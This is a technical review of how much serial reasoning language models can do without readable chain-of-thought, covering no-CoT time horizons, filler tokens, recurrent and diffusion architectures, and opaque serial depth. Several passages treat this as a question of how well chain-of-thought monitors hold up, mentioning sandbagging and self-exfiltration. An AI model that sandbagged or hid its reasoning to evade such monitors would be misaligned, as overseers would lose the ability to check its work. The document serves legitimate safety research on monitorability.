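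For Opus 4.5, filler closed only about an eighth of the gap between answering immediately and reasoning in writing. Filler helps GPT-6 Astra more. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that, on what appears to be the same set of competition problems, the model scored 77% when answering immediately and nearly 90% after 500 filler numbers, which is close to Opus 4.5's score with 12,000 reasoning tokens. GPT-6 Astra gained only about four points from filler on GPQA Diamond, and on one test of strategic reasoning even ten filler numbers lowered its score by 14 points.

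Reading only the filler would reveal nothing about this work. Readable text could also act as filler, because the network can compute something unrelated to the visible word at each position. Still, filler can only support work that splits into independent parts. Greenblatt says his results are consistent with filler helping only with arithmetic, where a model can often work out different parts of an expression in parallel.

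### Measuring one-pass ability in human minutes

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) suggests that the risk of Astra evading a chain-of-thought monitor may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. How reassuring this is depends on how much a model can do without written reasoning, which researchers now measure with the no-CoT time horizon.

They collect questions, estimate how long a person would need for each, and record whether the model gets it right immediately. They then fit a falling curve. If a question takes a person time t, the model's chance of answering correctly is

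1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵃ)

where a sets how steeply the curve falls. At t = h the chance is exactly one half, so h is the horizon.

The human times can be a model's estimates. In *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)* (Greenblatt, 2025), Opus 4.5 estimated how long each problem would take a typical participant in the AIME, an American contest for strong high-school students. Greenblatt found these estimates roughly reasonable, but he doubts that those below half a minute are very meaningful. With each problem repeated five times in the prompt, Opus 4.5 solved about half of the problems in the three-to-four-minute range. Greenblatt estimates that this repetition lengthens the time horizon by a factor of about 1.3.

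Think Fast, a 2026 study, covered many more kinds of task, using data on models from 2019 to April 2026. Its public test suite contains 37 benchmarks, ranging from arithmetic and chess puzzles to programming and spotting sabotage by AI agents. The answer is a single token in 31 of them and something longer, such as a program, in the other six. The fitting method gives every benchmark equal weight, corrects for lucky guesses and allows for uncertainty in the human times.

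GPT-5.5 had a horizon of 3.0 minutes in this study, with a 95% interval from 50 seconds to 62 minutes. The horizon had been doubling about once a year. The study's median forecast was that the horizon could pass 7 minutes by 2028, and its estimate for the end of the decade was 30 minutes.

### GPT-6 Astra outgrows the test

In September 2026 the Think Fast researchers ran GPT-6 Astra on the 37 benchmarks. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the model's horizon between 8 minutes and 1 hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. This agrees with the UK AI Security Institute's estimate of 30 minutes, which used only mathematics.

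Going from 3 minutes to 15–40 minutes would take just over two to almost four years at one doubling a year, but Astra came five months after the last data in the original study. Even 8 minutes is more than the study predicted for 2028.

The range is wide because the test was too easy for Astra. It scored at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks, compared with four for GPT-5.5, and the suite has few tasks long enough to show where Astra starts to fail. The fitted curve is therefore almost flat (a ≈ 0.28), so doubling the length of a task lowers the odds of success by only 17%, and an error of five percentage points near the middle of the curve doubles the estimated horizon. The curve puts Astra's success rate at 80% for one-minute tasks and 50% for tasks of two and a half hours.

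The researchers tried several ways around this problem:

| Benchmarks in the fit | Astra's horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| The 31 short-answer benchmarks | 2.5 hours | 13 minutes to far beyond the longest tasks |
| Only those where Astra's success varies between questions | 9 minutes | – |
| All 31, plus ten imaginary ones lasting 2 to 96 hours, each scored 0% | 19 minutes | 8 minutes to 1 hour |
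| All 31, plus three imaginary ones lasting 4, 8 and 16 hours, each scored 0% | 43 minutes | 10 minutes to 5 hours |

The published range comes from the fit with ten imaginary benchmarks on which Astra scores zero. The researchers defend the zeros by arguing that Astra would surely fail at some very long tasks, given that it already does badly on short puzzles such as sudoku. A commenter objected that the zeros are an assumption that the curve fitted to the real data contradicts. The objection is fair for the upper end of the range, since the suite doesn't test Astra on very long tasks. The lower end is firmer, because adding zeros pulls the estimate down, and even with twenty imaginary benchmarks the bottom of the interval never drops below 6 minutes.

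GPT-5.5's interval reached 62 minutes, so the two horizons alone don't prove that Astra is better. The individual benchmarks are more convincing, since Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37 and led by about 20 points on average. Scores rose from 1% to 55% on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 and from 44% to 100% on a test of causal reasoning. Some of this gain may be due to the instructions, since the researchers gave Astra a new prompt that was better at getting immediate answers.

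Memorised test questions could also inflate the scores. Subramani (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, at first suspected that OpenAI had trained Astra on the very problems in the tests. He therefore made up new questions that chain several facts together, like the one about when Obama's wife was born. One group asks for the chemical element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. The inventor is the one who gave his name to a certain city's airport, and the versions differ in how they identify the city:

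| How the question identifies the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The capital farthest down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The capital farthest down the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with Ulm described as Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol is an earlier OpenAI model. Each percentage comes from 20 or 50 attempts, and OpenAI's interface reported no reasoning tokens for any attempt. Astra did at least as well as Sol on all 24 of Subramani's prompts. He estimates that Astra can handle roughly four or five steps when some of the facts are obscure, and Sol two or three. He no longer strongly suspects contamination. His sample is small and he chose the questions himself, but the results are hard to explain by memory alone.

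### Human minutes and serial steps

A longer horizon doesn't mean that a model can do proportionally more steps in a row. Subramani thinks that a person who knew the relevant facts would need less than two minutes to answer the questions Astra gets wrong. Yet Astra's horizon is about 24 minutes on the competition problems and about 15 seconds on KenKen, a number puzzle similar to sudoku. If human time were a good measure of serial depth, these figures would be much closer together.

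People spend much of their time on work that a network can do quickly or in parallel. A chemist may need several minutes to remember or look up a reaction that a model retrieves in a few layers. This probably accounts for part of Astra's score on GPQA Diamond, which depends heavily on knowledge.

Parallel search can also replace steps that a person would take one at a time. In a counting problem, for example, a network can test many cases at once to find the right one. The filler experiments support this explanation. Filler adds room for parallel computation but no depth, so if Astra can solve a problem only with filler, it already had enough depth and lacked only that room.

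A network can shorten some chains by merging steps, as with the cups. Astra gets a perfect score on a benchmark that requires up to ten lookups in a row, about twice as many as it manages in Subramani's questions. If the links are all in the prompt, as seems likely, the network can combine them in pairs and cover ten lookups in about four rounds. It can't easily do this with facts from memory, because it has to identify the city before it can recall the airport.

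The jump puzzled Subramani because Astra's serial depth is apparently within a factor of two of GPT-4's. He now suspects that the way Astra reuses its layers makes the available depth more useful (discussed in a later section). In any case, the horizon has grown much faster than the depth, so most of that growth must come from better use of each pass.

For monitoring, which tasks a model can do without written steps matters more than how it does them. Subramani guesses that simple sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test, needs between zero and three steps. Astra can already do that many without writing anything down. He expects an AI system to need many more steps to copy itself out of a company's control, though he doesn't know how many.

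## Why has token-by-token generation outlasted rival designs?

Writing one token at a time is slow because each forward pass has to wait for the one before it. Researchers have tried for years to replace it with designs that write many tokens at once or do more of the computation inside the network, yet nearly all leading models still write token by token. A common explanation is that an autoregressive transformer trains in parallel but can compute serially for as many steps as the task requires when it generates text, while rival designs give up one of these advantages.

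### Fast to train, deep in use

In the five-cup example, if a training text contains the worked solution, the model can learn every line in the same pass because the line before it is already in the text. When the model later solves a new cup problem, it has to write the lines in order. The computation is therefore short during training but can be as long as necessary when the model is used.

It also helps that every step is the same task, predicting a token from the ones before it, so one set of parameters can learn from every position in a text. In *Continuous diffusion language models*, Dieleman (2026) credits this approach for the rise of large language models, although he helped develop some of the rival designs at Google DeepMind.

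### The parallelism trade-off

Before the transformer, the usual network for text was the recurrent neural network (RNN). It reads one token at a time and keeps a state, a vector that it updates with every token:

hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, xₜ)

Here xₜ is the new token and h is the state. If f can be any function, a single layer can track the five cups through any number of swaps without writing out intermediate steps, because the state holds the current arrangement and f applies the next swap. But the network can't compute state 1,000 until it has state 999, so training it on a text of n tokens in the ordinary way takes n steps in a row, however many processors are available.

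No design can fully combine this power with parallel training. If a network can process a whole text in a few sequential steps, one pass can't solve a problem that needs more steps than that. Researchers call this the parallelism trade-off. Autoregressive models get around it because they need to feed each token back into the network only when they generate text. During training, the text already exists, so the network can process all of its tokens in parallel.

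Merrill, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?*, estimate the trade-off by the depth of circuits whose gates have two inputs. A transformer's pass over n tokens needs a depth of about log n, while an RNN whose numbers have about log n bits probably needs about (log n)². For texts of 64,000 to a million tokens, log₂ n is 16 to 20 and its square is 256 to 400, so the RNN would take 16 to 20 times as long even with unlimited processors. An RNN with much longer numbers in its state can solve P-complete problems. Its depth then can't be limited to any fixed power of log n, on the standard assumption that some problems in P can't be solved by circuits that shallow.

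The "probably" depends on the maze in which every room has one exit. Merrill and colleagues prove that solving the maze stays just as hard when the rooms are listed so that every exit leads to a later room. An RNN can then solve it in one pass by storing the current room's number, but no known circuit solves it with depth much below (log n)².

They also trained several kinds of network on mazes of up to 100 rooms and tested them on mazes of up to 300. All did well at the sizes they had trained on, but only the RNN stayed nearly perfect on larger mazes. A transformer with enough layers could solve a 300-room maze by merging steps, as with the cups, so the experiment is probably better evidence of what each design learns easily than of its theoretical limits.

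Some researchers think the difficulty of training RNNs is no longer a serious obstacle. *ParaRNN* (2025) reports that even classical RNNs can now train efficiently at scale and compete with modern designs. *ParaTTT* (2026) explains that ParaRNN's method treats all the RNN's states over a text as unknowns and solves for them together. The method starts from a guess, replaces the update function f with a linear approximation around that guess, solves this simpler problem in parallel and uses the solution as the next guess.

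Merrill and colleagues point out that this kind of method takes about (log n)² time on well-behaved systems, as their theory predicts. If it needs only a few rounds on every text, the trained network is doing a shallow computation, because deep serial work would take many rounds. ParaRNN makes recurrence easier to try, but it doesn't remove the trade-off between parallelism and serial depth.

### Mamba, DeltaNet and the linear update

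State-space models such as Mamba and linear recurrent networks such as DeltaNet are a compromise. They have a state, as an RNN does, but they update it in a way that still permits parallel training:

Sₜ = Aₜ Sₜ₋₁ + bₜ

The state S is now a matrix. The network computes Aₜ and bₜ from the current token, not the state, so it can compute them for all tokens at once. The rest can also run in parallel because two linear updates merge into one. "Double it and add 1" followed by "triple it and add 4" is the same as "multiply it by 6 and add 7". The merged rule is no more complicated than the originals, so the network can merge n updates in about log n rounds, as with the cups. With a nonlinear f, the merged rule usually gets more complicated at every round.

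What such a model can track depends on which matrices Aₜ it can use. In Mamba, Aₜ is diagonal, so it multiplies each row of the state by its own factor. This can shrink or erase a row's contents but can't move them to another row. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* proves that one pass of a model with diagonal Aₜ stays within TC0, as one pass of a transformer does. So if TC0 is smaller than NC1, Mamba can't track five cups through arbitrarily long lists either, even though it looks recurrent.

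DeltaNet uses a richer matrix:

Aₜ = I − β k kᵀ

In the matrix I − βkkᵀ, I is the identity matrix, which changes nothing, k is a vector of length 1, and β is a number. The network computes k and β from the current token. Each of the state's five rows stands for one of the five places. When k = (1, −1, 0, 0, 0)/√2 and β = 2, the matrix swaps the first two rows and leaves the rest alone, which represents swapping two cups. When β = 1, it replaces both rows with their average, so the state no longer records which of the two cups was where.

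Merrill and colleagues cite a proof by Grazzi and colleagues that at fixed precision DeltaNet can't compute parity if β stays between 0 and 1, but can if β may go up to 2.

Merrill and colleagues place the limit of even the best linear models at a class called PNC1, which resembles NC1 except that its gates add and multiply whole numbers instead of combining bits. DeltaNet and a similar design, RWKV-7, reach this limit with four layers. They can, for example, multiply a long list of 3 × 3 matrices and check whether one entry of the result is positive. For texts of up to a million tokens, the extra power requires only about three times the circuit depth of NC1, and these models probably still can't solve the maze.

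DeltaNet trains almost as fast as a transformer and, if TC0 is smaller than NC1, can do more serial work in one pass. If the amount of serial work per pass determined which design people use, DeltaNet should have replaced the transformer.

*The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu, 2026) suggests why recurrent and linear models haven't replaced transformers. A transformer keeps the vectors for all earlier tokens and can look up any of them later, so it can often retrieve a fact that a recurrent network would have had to carry forward in its state. A linear model must compress all earlier tokens into a fixed-size state.

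Hybrid networks combine the abilities of transformers and recurrent designs such as DeltaNet. Mozer and colleagues cite work in which a network that mixed ordinary transformer layers with layers of a DeltaNet variant was more powerful than either design alone, in theory and in practice. Merrill and colleagues note that RWKV-7 and models in the DeltaNet family have both been trained at large scale, the latter by the team behind the Chinese Kimi models.

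The success of these designs would count against the pure transformer but not against autoregression. A language model built on Mamba or DeltaNet still writes one token at a time and still needs a chain of thought for problems beyond PNC1, though it carries more information from token to token without putting it into words.

### Writing many tokens at once

Text diffusion is a more direct challenge. In masked diffusion, the model starts with a row of blanks. It predicts the token at every blank in one pass, keeps some of its predictions, and predicts the rest again with those tokens in place. Another version starts from random tokens and replaces them over several passes.

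Google DeepMind's DiffusionGemma, an open model released in June 2026, uses random tokens. It revises a whole block of 256 tokens in every pass, usually for about 12 passes. Then it adds the finished block to the text and starts the next one, so it is still autoregressive from block to block.

DiffusionGemma's advantage is speed. When a chip serves one user, it spends most of its time fetching the network's parameters from memory and little on arithmetic, so processing extra tokens in the same pass adds relatively little time. According to Google DeepMind's *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026), a pass over 256 tokens takes 3.2 times as long as a pass for one token. The model produces about 1,460 tokens per second on a single H100 chip. Gemma 4, the autoregressive model it was made from, produces 204, or 303 with speculative decoding, which drafts several tokens quickly and has the main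 model check them together. In the launch announcement, *DiffusionGemma* (2026), O'Donoghue and Flennerhag promised a smaller gain of up to four times the speed.

DiffusionGemma's advantage is currently largest for someone running a model alone. It shrinks when a chip serves many people at once, because the chip is already busy with arithmetic. At around 32 simultaneous requests, Gemma 4 starts to produce more total text than DiffusionGemma. That crossover could move, because Google DeepMind had not yet tuned its software for large groups of users.

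Parallel writing also lowers quality, because tokens picked in the same pass can't depend on one another. If a sentence could end in "New York" or "Los Angeles", the network may pick "New" for one blank and "Angeles" for the next. More passes reduce such errors but use up the time saved. *Parallelism and Generation Order in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) finds that masked diffusion models still trail autoregressive models of similar size, mainly because of these lost connections between tokens.

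Sudoku is an exception. The same study finds that diffusion models tend to fill in the easier blanks first, which a model writing strictly from left to right can't do. Hard Sudoku puzzles were the example of a serial task, but the diffusion models' advantage comes from choosing the order of the steps. An autoregressive model can also choose the order if it writes out its working before it fills in the grid.

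### Does diffusion add serial depth?

Liu and colleagues argue that diffusion models can't do as much serial work as a chain of thought, even though they run many passes in a row. They propose the Serial Scaling Hypothesis, which holds that progress on many important problems, such as reasoning, decision-making and physical simulation, requires more serial steps and not just more parallel computation.

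Their evidence includes published experiments. On four mathematics benchmarks, longer chains of reasoning beat a majority vote over many short ones that used the same total number of tokens. In a simulated robot task, a network with 8 narrow layers did better than one with 4 layers, each 16 times as wide.

The hypothesis is less convincing about particular tasks. Liu and colleagues list mathematical questions as inherently serial because school problems look like arithmetic circuits, and evaluating circuits is P-complete. But P-completeness describes the hardest cases as problems grow without limit, and a school problem has only a few steps. GPT-6 Astra solves most of one set of competition problems without writing out any reasoning, which suggests that many real problems need far fewer serial steps than the worst case. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a parallel method may solve most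 cases that arise in practice, or give a good enough approximation.

They prove that if a single pass of the network is in TC0, the diffusion model as a whole solves only problems in TC0, even with infinitely many passes. The proof builds on an earlier result that the error from using T passes shrinks roughly as d/T, where d is the number of dimensions in which correct outputs can vary. If d stays fixed as problems get longer, a fixed number of passes gives the right answer more than half the time. A fixed number of shallow passes is still a shallow computation, and a majority vote over several copies removes the remaining randomness.

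A network that removes noise perfectly has to do so at every noise level, including that of the first pass, when its input is only noise and the question. If there is just one correct answer, the best guess at that point is the answer itself, so the network must be able to find it in one pass, and later passes only sharpen the result.

The theorem has exceptions that matter for language models. It applies to models that add random noise to continuous numbers, whereas DiffusionGemma replaces whole tokens. It also fails if d grows with the problem, which can happen when the model fills in pages of working as well as the answer. And it doesn't cover a network that removes noise poorly.

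Svete and Sabharwal (2025), in *On the Reasoning Abilities of Masked Diffusion Language Models*, confirm the pessimistic result for masked diffusion models that fill blanks in random order and predict every one perfectly. Such a model stays within AC0, because it may have to fill in the answer before any of the working. This limit doesn't apply to a model that can choose which blanks to fill and revise earlier choices. That model can do anything a chain of thought can, because it can fill one blank at a time from left to right.

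Writing many tokens in each pass can also be faster. To track five cups through n swaps, a model can combine every neighbouring pair of swaps into a single rule in one pass, combine those rules in pairs in the next, and finish in about log n passes. A chain of thought with only about log n tokens adds no computational power, and the obvious chain for this problem writes out the arrangement after every swap, so its length grows in proportion to n.

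The problems a diffusion model can solve depend on how many passes it makes. With a constant number, it can solve only problems in AC0. If the number grows as a power of log n, where n is the input length, it can solve the problems that parallelise well (the class NC). P-complete problems need more passes than that, on the usual assumption that P ≠ NC, so writing in parallel saves little on them. Svete and Sabharwal conclude that autoregressive models solve these problems more efficiently than diffusion models do. They caution that their proofs assume a model that chooses perfectly which blanks to fill, and this may be hard to learn.

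The two papers agree more than their main claims suggest. Diffusion gains depth if its passes write down intermediate results and build on them, but little if they only refine one answer.

Google DeepMind tested DiffusionGemma in both modes, which helps to show what parallel writing costs in practice. The scores below are percentages, and all the models could reason before they answered:

| Benchmark | DiffusionGemma, parallel | DiffusionGemma, token by token | Gemma 4 | Mercury 2 |
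|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 96.3 | 96.6 | 96.7 | 96.5 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | 69.1 | 71.4 | 77.1 | 79.4 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 73.2 | 79.8 | 82.3 | 75.2 |
| BIG-Bench Extra Hard (reasoning) | 47.6 | 59.1 | 64.8 | 48.9 |
| AIME 2026 (competition mathematics) | 69.1 | 84.2 | 88.3 | 91.7 |

Switching the same network from parallel to token-by-token writing adds 15 points on AIME and almost nothing on GSM8K, as would be expected if harder problems need more serial steps. But the pattern could also come from longer answers, which average about 5,200 tokens in token-by-token mode and 4,000 in parallel mode, or from the connections between tokens that parallel writing loses. Mercury 2, a commercial diffusion model of undisclosed size, beats Gemma 4 on AIME, so diffusion models can score well there.

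In parallel mode, DiffusionGemma wrote about 6,400 tokens per AIME problem in only 391 passes and still got 69% of the problems right. Much of a normal chain of thought on such problems therefore can't be strictly serial. Writing 6,000 tokens one at a time allows 6,000 passes in a row, but the problem may need only a few hundred.

### Where diffusion stands in late 2026

Interest in diffusion has grown, but its old weaknesses remain. *Next-Concept Modeling* (Ré, 2026) lists three: quality drops quickly when the model generates text in fewer passes, each pass has to process the whole sequence, and training needs many passes over the data.

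Training also takes more compute. Dieleman cites a 2023 study in which a model that added noise to the tokens' vectors was 64 times less efficient to train than an autoregressive one. *Continuous Diffusion Scales Competitively* updates that model and reports a 20-fold gap. This is a big improvement, but a developer would need a strong reason to use 20 times as much compute for the same quality.

Developers often reduce the training a diffusion model needs by starting from a finished autoregressive model. Google DeepMind made DiffusionGemma from Gemma 4 with less than 10% of the original number of training tokens. The fastest diffusion models may therefore continue to depend on autoregressive training.

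Autoregression and diffusion are also merging. *Unlocking Lossless Speedups in LLMs via Discrete Diffusion* (Liu, 2026) presents Uno, which keeps an autoregressive model and adds a small set of diffusion parameters that generate several tokens at once. It runs up to three times as fast without changing the quality of the output. An 8-billion-parameter version beat DiffusionGemma and Mercury 2 on all the paper's tests of tool use, programming and long texts. If this approach spreads, diffusion will speed up autoregressive models instead of replacing them. Dieleman thinks the two may well coexist, sometimes within one system.

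### Causes that have nothing to do with serial power

Autoregressive transformers became dominant before models wrote long chains of thought. By Dieleman's account, their position was not yet secure in 2021, and the turning point was ChatGPT in late 2022. The first reasoning models came two years later. The ability to compute serially for thousands of tokens is a reason to keep the design now, but it can't explain why the design first became dominant. Efficient training on existing text is a better explanation.

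Autoregressive transformers also benefit from caching during inference. Each token attends only to earlier tokens, so its vectors never change once computed. The model can store what later tokens need and compute one new column of the grid at a time. In a diffusion model, every token can attend to every other, so changing one word changes the vectors of all the others. DiffusionGemma can reuse stored results for finished blocks but not for the block it is working on.

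Autoregressive generation also suits reinforcement learning, which trains a model by making successful answers more likely. This is easier when the model's probability of writing an answer is known. An autoregressive model gives that probability directly, as the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens. The probability is harder to compute for a diffusion model, which can reach the same text by many routes. Reinforcement learning is still possible, though, and Google DeepMind used it on DiffusionGemma.

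Another reason is that thousands of engineers have developed chips, software and training methods around autoregressive transformers, and a new design has to compete before anyone has done the same for it. Dieleman suspects that researchers' beliefs also matter. They largely dropped continuous diffusion for language after 2023 and returned to it in 2026, and several of the new papers argue that the old consensus against it was wrong. He admits that his explanations for this are speculative. But if researchers could misjudge continuous diffusion for three years, the lack of a successful rival is only moderate evidence that none is possible.

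### The case against writing everything down

Mozer and colleagues accept that transformers need written reasoning to get around their limited depth, but consider it a poor solution. A transformer can't pass results down to lower layers, so each update to its picture of a situation ends up in a higher layer than the last, until it reaches the top of the network.

Mozer and colleagues give the example of a man who takes a day off, gets out his fishing pole and drives to the bank. When asked about footwear, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash took the bank to be a riverbank. When then asked whether the man would find a cash machine there, it answered that this was highly likely. An earlier study they cite, of a smaller Google model, suggests why. The model's lower layers held a mixture of both meanings of "bank", and only the higher layers settled on the river. At later words, the lower layers started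 again from the mixture.

Mozer and colleagues call written reasoning a "cop out" when it is used for ordinary understanding. People talk themselves through a calculus problem, but they don't keep reminding themselves how two characters in a novel are related. A model that has to write such things down wastes computation and fills up its context.

Their examples are weaker than the general argument. They note that newer models rarely make the mistake about the bank. In another example, a version of Gemini that reasons in writing picked the secret number 42, then answered "lower" when the user guessed 42. The number was in its text, so depth can't be the whole problem. Still, tracking state through tokens is wasteful. Claude Sonnet 5.5 used almost 28,000 tokens to follow 1,000 room swaps, which a small RNN could do with 1,000 state updates.

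They also accept that there is a trade-off with parallelism, because a model that can update any kind of state indefinitely has to process text serially during training. To limit the serial processing, they suggest that developers could train an ordinary transformer in parallel and add recurrence only at the end, or let the network update its state once per sentence instead of once per token. They think looped transformers, which repeat their layers, don't solve the problem because the state still moves further up the layers with every update.

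### Arguments over latent reasoning

Others want to go further and move most reasoning out of text and into the network's internal vectors. Thirteen arguments recur in this debate, six for the change and seven against.

The most common argument for latent reasoning is that a token carries much less information than the vector behind it. Sceptics reply that language may be close to the best medium available. Human text is full of reasoning, and no similar supply of reasoning in vectors exists. A model also has to produce text in the end, so it would have to translate any internal concepts that were very different from ours.

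Supporters also expect gradient descent to find better reasoning procedures if they can run inside the network than if every step has to be put into words. They add that, in the limit, a model with hidden recurrence can do everything that a chain of thought can, and more. This is true but does little to settle the dispute, which is about how efficiently such a model can be trained. The parallelism trade-off makes training less efficient. Developers also rarely let a training run last more than six months, so if each pass takes longer, the run includes fewer training steps.

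Researchers have known for thirty years that training through long recurrences is unstable, and if there were an easy remedy, someone would probably have found it. But many recent papers propose partial remedies, such as converting a trained transformer into a recurrent model. GPT-6 Astra, which reuses its layers within a pass, makes past failures a less persuasive argument against recurrence than they were in 2025.

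Comparisons with people also give mixed evidence. Some people report thinking without an inner voice, and a study of 11 patients found no link between impaired inner speech and the ability to plan and control attention. But most people think partly in words and write things down when a problem gets long. Words may also protect a long chain of reasoning from error, because a small disturbance that would alter a vector usually leaves a word unchanged. None of this is strong evidence about neural networks.

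Developers have two further reasons not to switch, both of which depend on being able to read a model's reasoning. First, they and their customers use the reasoning to find out why a model misunderstood an instruction, and developers can also use it to detect misuse. Second, readable reasoning helps with safety, and researchers from several leading companies have publicly supported preserving it. These reasons could outweigh a small gain in capability, but competition would make it hard for developers to give up a large one.

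The remaining argument for switching to recurrence is the growth of reinforcement learning. The main objection to recurrence is its slow training, which is mostly a problem when models learn from existing text. Developers once used about 100 times as much computation for that phase as for later training, but xAI's 2025 announcement of Grok 4 implied that the two amounts had become roughly equal.

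### Serial steps need not be words

All these results concern how many steps must happen in sequence, and none requires that a person be able to read the steps. Svete and Sabharwal prove that their diffusion models, which pass text from one step to the next, are equivalent to looped transformers that pass vectors and have extra blank tokens. The text version needs somewhat more space because a token holds less information than a vector.

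Tracking five cups as they are swapped takes the same computation wherever a model stores their arrangement. An RNN can keep it in its state, DeltaNet can keep it in five rows of a matrix, and a language model can write it in its chain of thought as C D E A B. All three make the same swaps in the same order, but only the chain of thought leaves a record that a monitor can read.

The practical advantage of words is faster training, mainly on existing text. Human writing already contains many of the intermediate steps, so the network can learn them all in parallel. In reinforcement learning, the model has to generate the steps itself, one after another anyway, so a hidden recurrence adds much less to the training time. The practical case for words is therefore weakest in reinforcement learning, the phase of training that has grown the most.

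## How much serial computation can a model do between two readable tokens?

If only written steps leave a record, it helps to know how much a model can compute before it has to write the next one. The number of layers gives a rough idea, but "layer" has no exact meaning. An attention layer does more operations in a row than a matrix multiplication, and it is unclear whether a normalisation step, which rescales a vector to a standard size, counts as a layer.

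Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead use circuit depth to define opaque serial depth, the length of the longest computation a system can do between two points that people can read. They care about depth because, if widely believed conjectures hold, low-depth circuits can't solve the general problem of planning a series of actions with uncertain outcomes. A model with little depth should therefore struggle to do much planning in one pass. As with the cups, the result is about problems that grow without limit, so it doesn't give the length of plan that a particular depth allows.

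### Counting gates

The circuits resemble the ones in the proofs, except that each wire carries a fixed-precision number instead of a single bit. Brown-Cohen and colleagues allow a gate to add two numbers, multiply them, or combine them by any other associative operation, such as taking the larger. A gate may also apply a piecewise smooth function to one number, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves the others unchanged. Every gate on a path adds 1 to the path's length.

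Many different circuits compute the same function, so the depth of a network f is that of the shallowest one:

Depth(f) = min over circuits C of (max over paths P in C of the length of P)

Only circuits whose size is polynomial in the network's number of parameters qualify. Without this limit, a circuit could be a table that lists the output for every possible combination of inputs. Such a table has a depth of about n for n inputs, however long the original computation was. The limit hardly affects current transformers, because they have so many inputs that the table would be deeper than the network. The limit could matter for future designs that compute for much longer.

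Brown-Cohen and colleagues work through an example network with one input number, two hidden layers of four units each and one output number. Each hidden unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products and applies ReLU. The output is computed the same way, but without the ReLU.

| Part of the network | Multiply | Add | ReLU | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
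| Second hidden layer | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Output | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | | | | 9 |

The four multiplications in a unit happen at the same time, so they add only 1 to the depth. Adding the four products takes two rounds, because the circuit first adds them in pairs and then adds the two results. In general, a sum of n numbers takes log₂ n rounds, rounded up, so extra width adds very little depth. If the hidden layers had 4,096 units instead of four, each of the two sums would take 12 rounds, and the total depth would rise only from 9 to 29.

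For a language model, the circuit contains one copy of the network for each token, and each copy's output feeds into all the later copies. A path can run through every copy, but if people can read the tokens, each token ends one opaque path and starts another, so the opaque depth is only that of a single forward pass. Brown-Cohen and colleagues want AI systems to have high serial depth and low opaque depth.

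### The Gemma 3 figures

They calculated the depth of Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google DeepMind, for the longest text each model accepts. Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted the calculations from the models' code, and the researchers checked them. They also wrote a program that calculates a network's depth from its code.

| Model | Layers | Depth by hand | Depth by program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,490 | 5,728 |
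| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,206 | 7,958 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,754 | 11,268 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,662 | 14,856 |

The largest model has about 27 times as many parameters as the smallest but only 2.6 times the depth. Depth depends mostly on the number of layers, at 173 to 188 per layer. In the 1B model, a typical layer has a depth of 169: 71 from attention, 28 from the feedforward network, 68 from four normalisation steps and 2 from two final additions.

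The program's figures are about 28% higher because it misses shortcuts. For example, if the code multiplies two vectors and then adds a constant, the program counts the addition as an extra step, although a circuit can include the constant in the sum it is already computing. But the program takes seconds, whereas checking a new design by hand can take hours.

For transformers in general, the opaque serial depth is

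O(L(log T + log D))

L is the number of layers, T is the number of tokens in the text, and D is the number of entries in each token's vector. The O means the depth grows at most in proportion to the expression in brackets. Each layer contributes log D because its matrix multiplications sum about D products, and log T because attention sums values from up to T positions. The TC0 proofs could treat a layer's depth as constant because a majority gate takes any number of inputs, while these gates take at most two.

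Lengthening the text barely increases the serial depth. Only four of the 26 layers in Gemma 3 1B attend to the whole text, and the others attend only to the last 512 tokens, so doubling the text's length adds 8 to a depth of more than 4,000.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also ran their program on a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer contains many feedforward networks, called experts, but uses only a few of them for each token. The experts run in parallel, so a developer can add parameters without adding layers. The program gave a depth of 4,096 for the test model, which had 91 billion parameters and used 11 billion per token. Gemma 3 12B uses a similar number of parameters per token, but its depth was 11,268. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that mixture-of-experts models are probably shallower.

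The comparison isn't controlled, because the test model had 28 layers and a text of 512 tokens, while Gemma had 48 layers and 128,000 tokens. Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) later found the opposite in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, where they ran the same program on two Gemma 4 models, both with texts of 256,000 tokens. It gave 21,235 for the mixture-of-experts model with 26 billion parameters and 13,750 for the ordinary model with 31 billion. Using experts therefore doesn't guarantee a shallow network, though some of the gap could come from shortcuts that the program misses in one design and not the other.

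### Which tokens count as readable?

All of these figures assume that people can read the tokens. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave it to the user to decide which points in a computation are readable. They suggest judging this by testing whether a person or another model can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the content at a given point, or by checking whether training optimised that content to imitate human writing or for some other purpose.

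Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, turn the second idea into a fixed rule. Most of them work at Redwood Research, a non-profit organisation for AI safety. They call their version NLS depth, for "natural-language-rooted node"-separated depth. A model's output counts as readable if it meets three conditions:

- The model first learned to produce that output by imitating material that people understand, such as text, code or images.
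- The output consists only of tokens that got their meaning from this early training, apart from a few with a fixed purpose, such as marking the end of a text.
- The developer hasn't changed the model so that it treats the tokens as some other kind of data, for instance as a code for its own internal vectors.

An ordinary reasoning model meets all three conditions, even after heavy reinforcement learning. A model that reasons in newly invented tokens fails the second, so its opaque depth grows with every token it writes. Text that a model saves as notes or sends to other models does not add to this depth, but stored vectors would.

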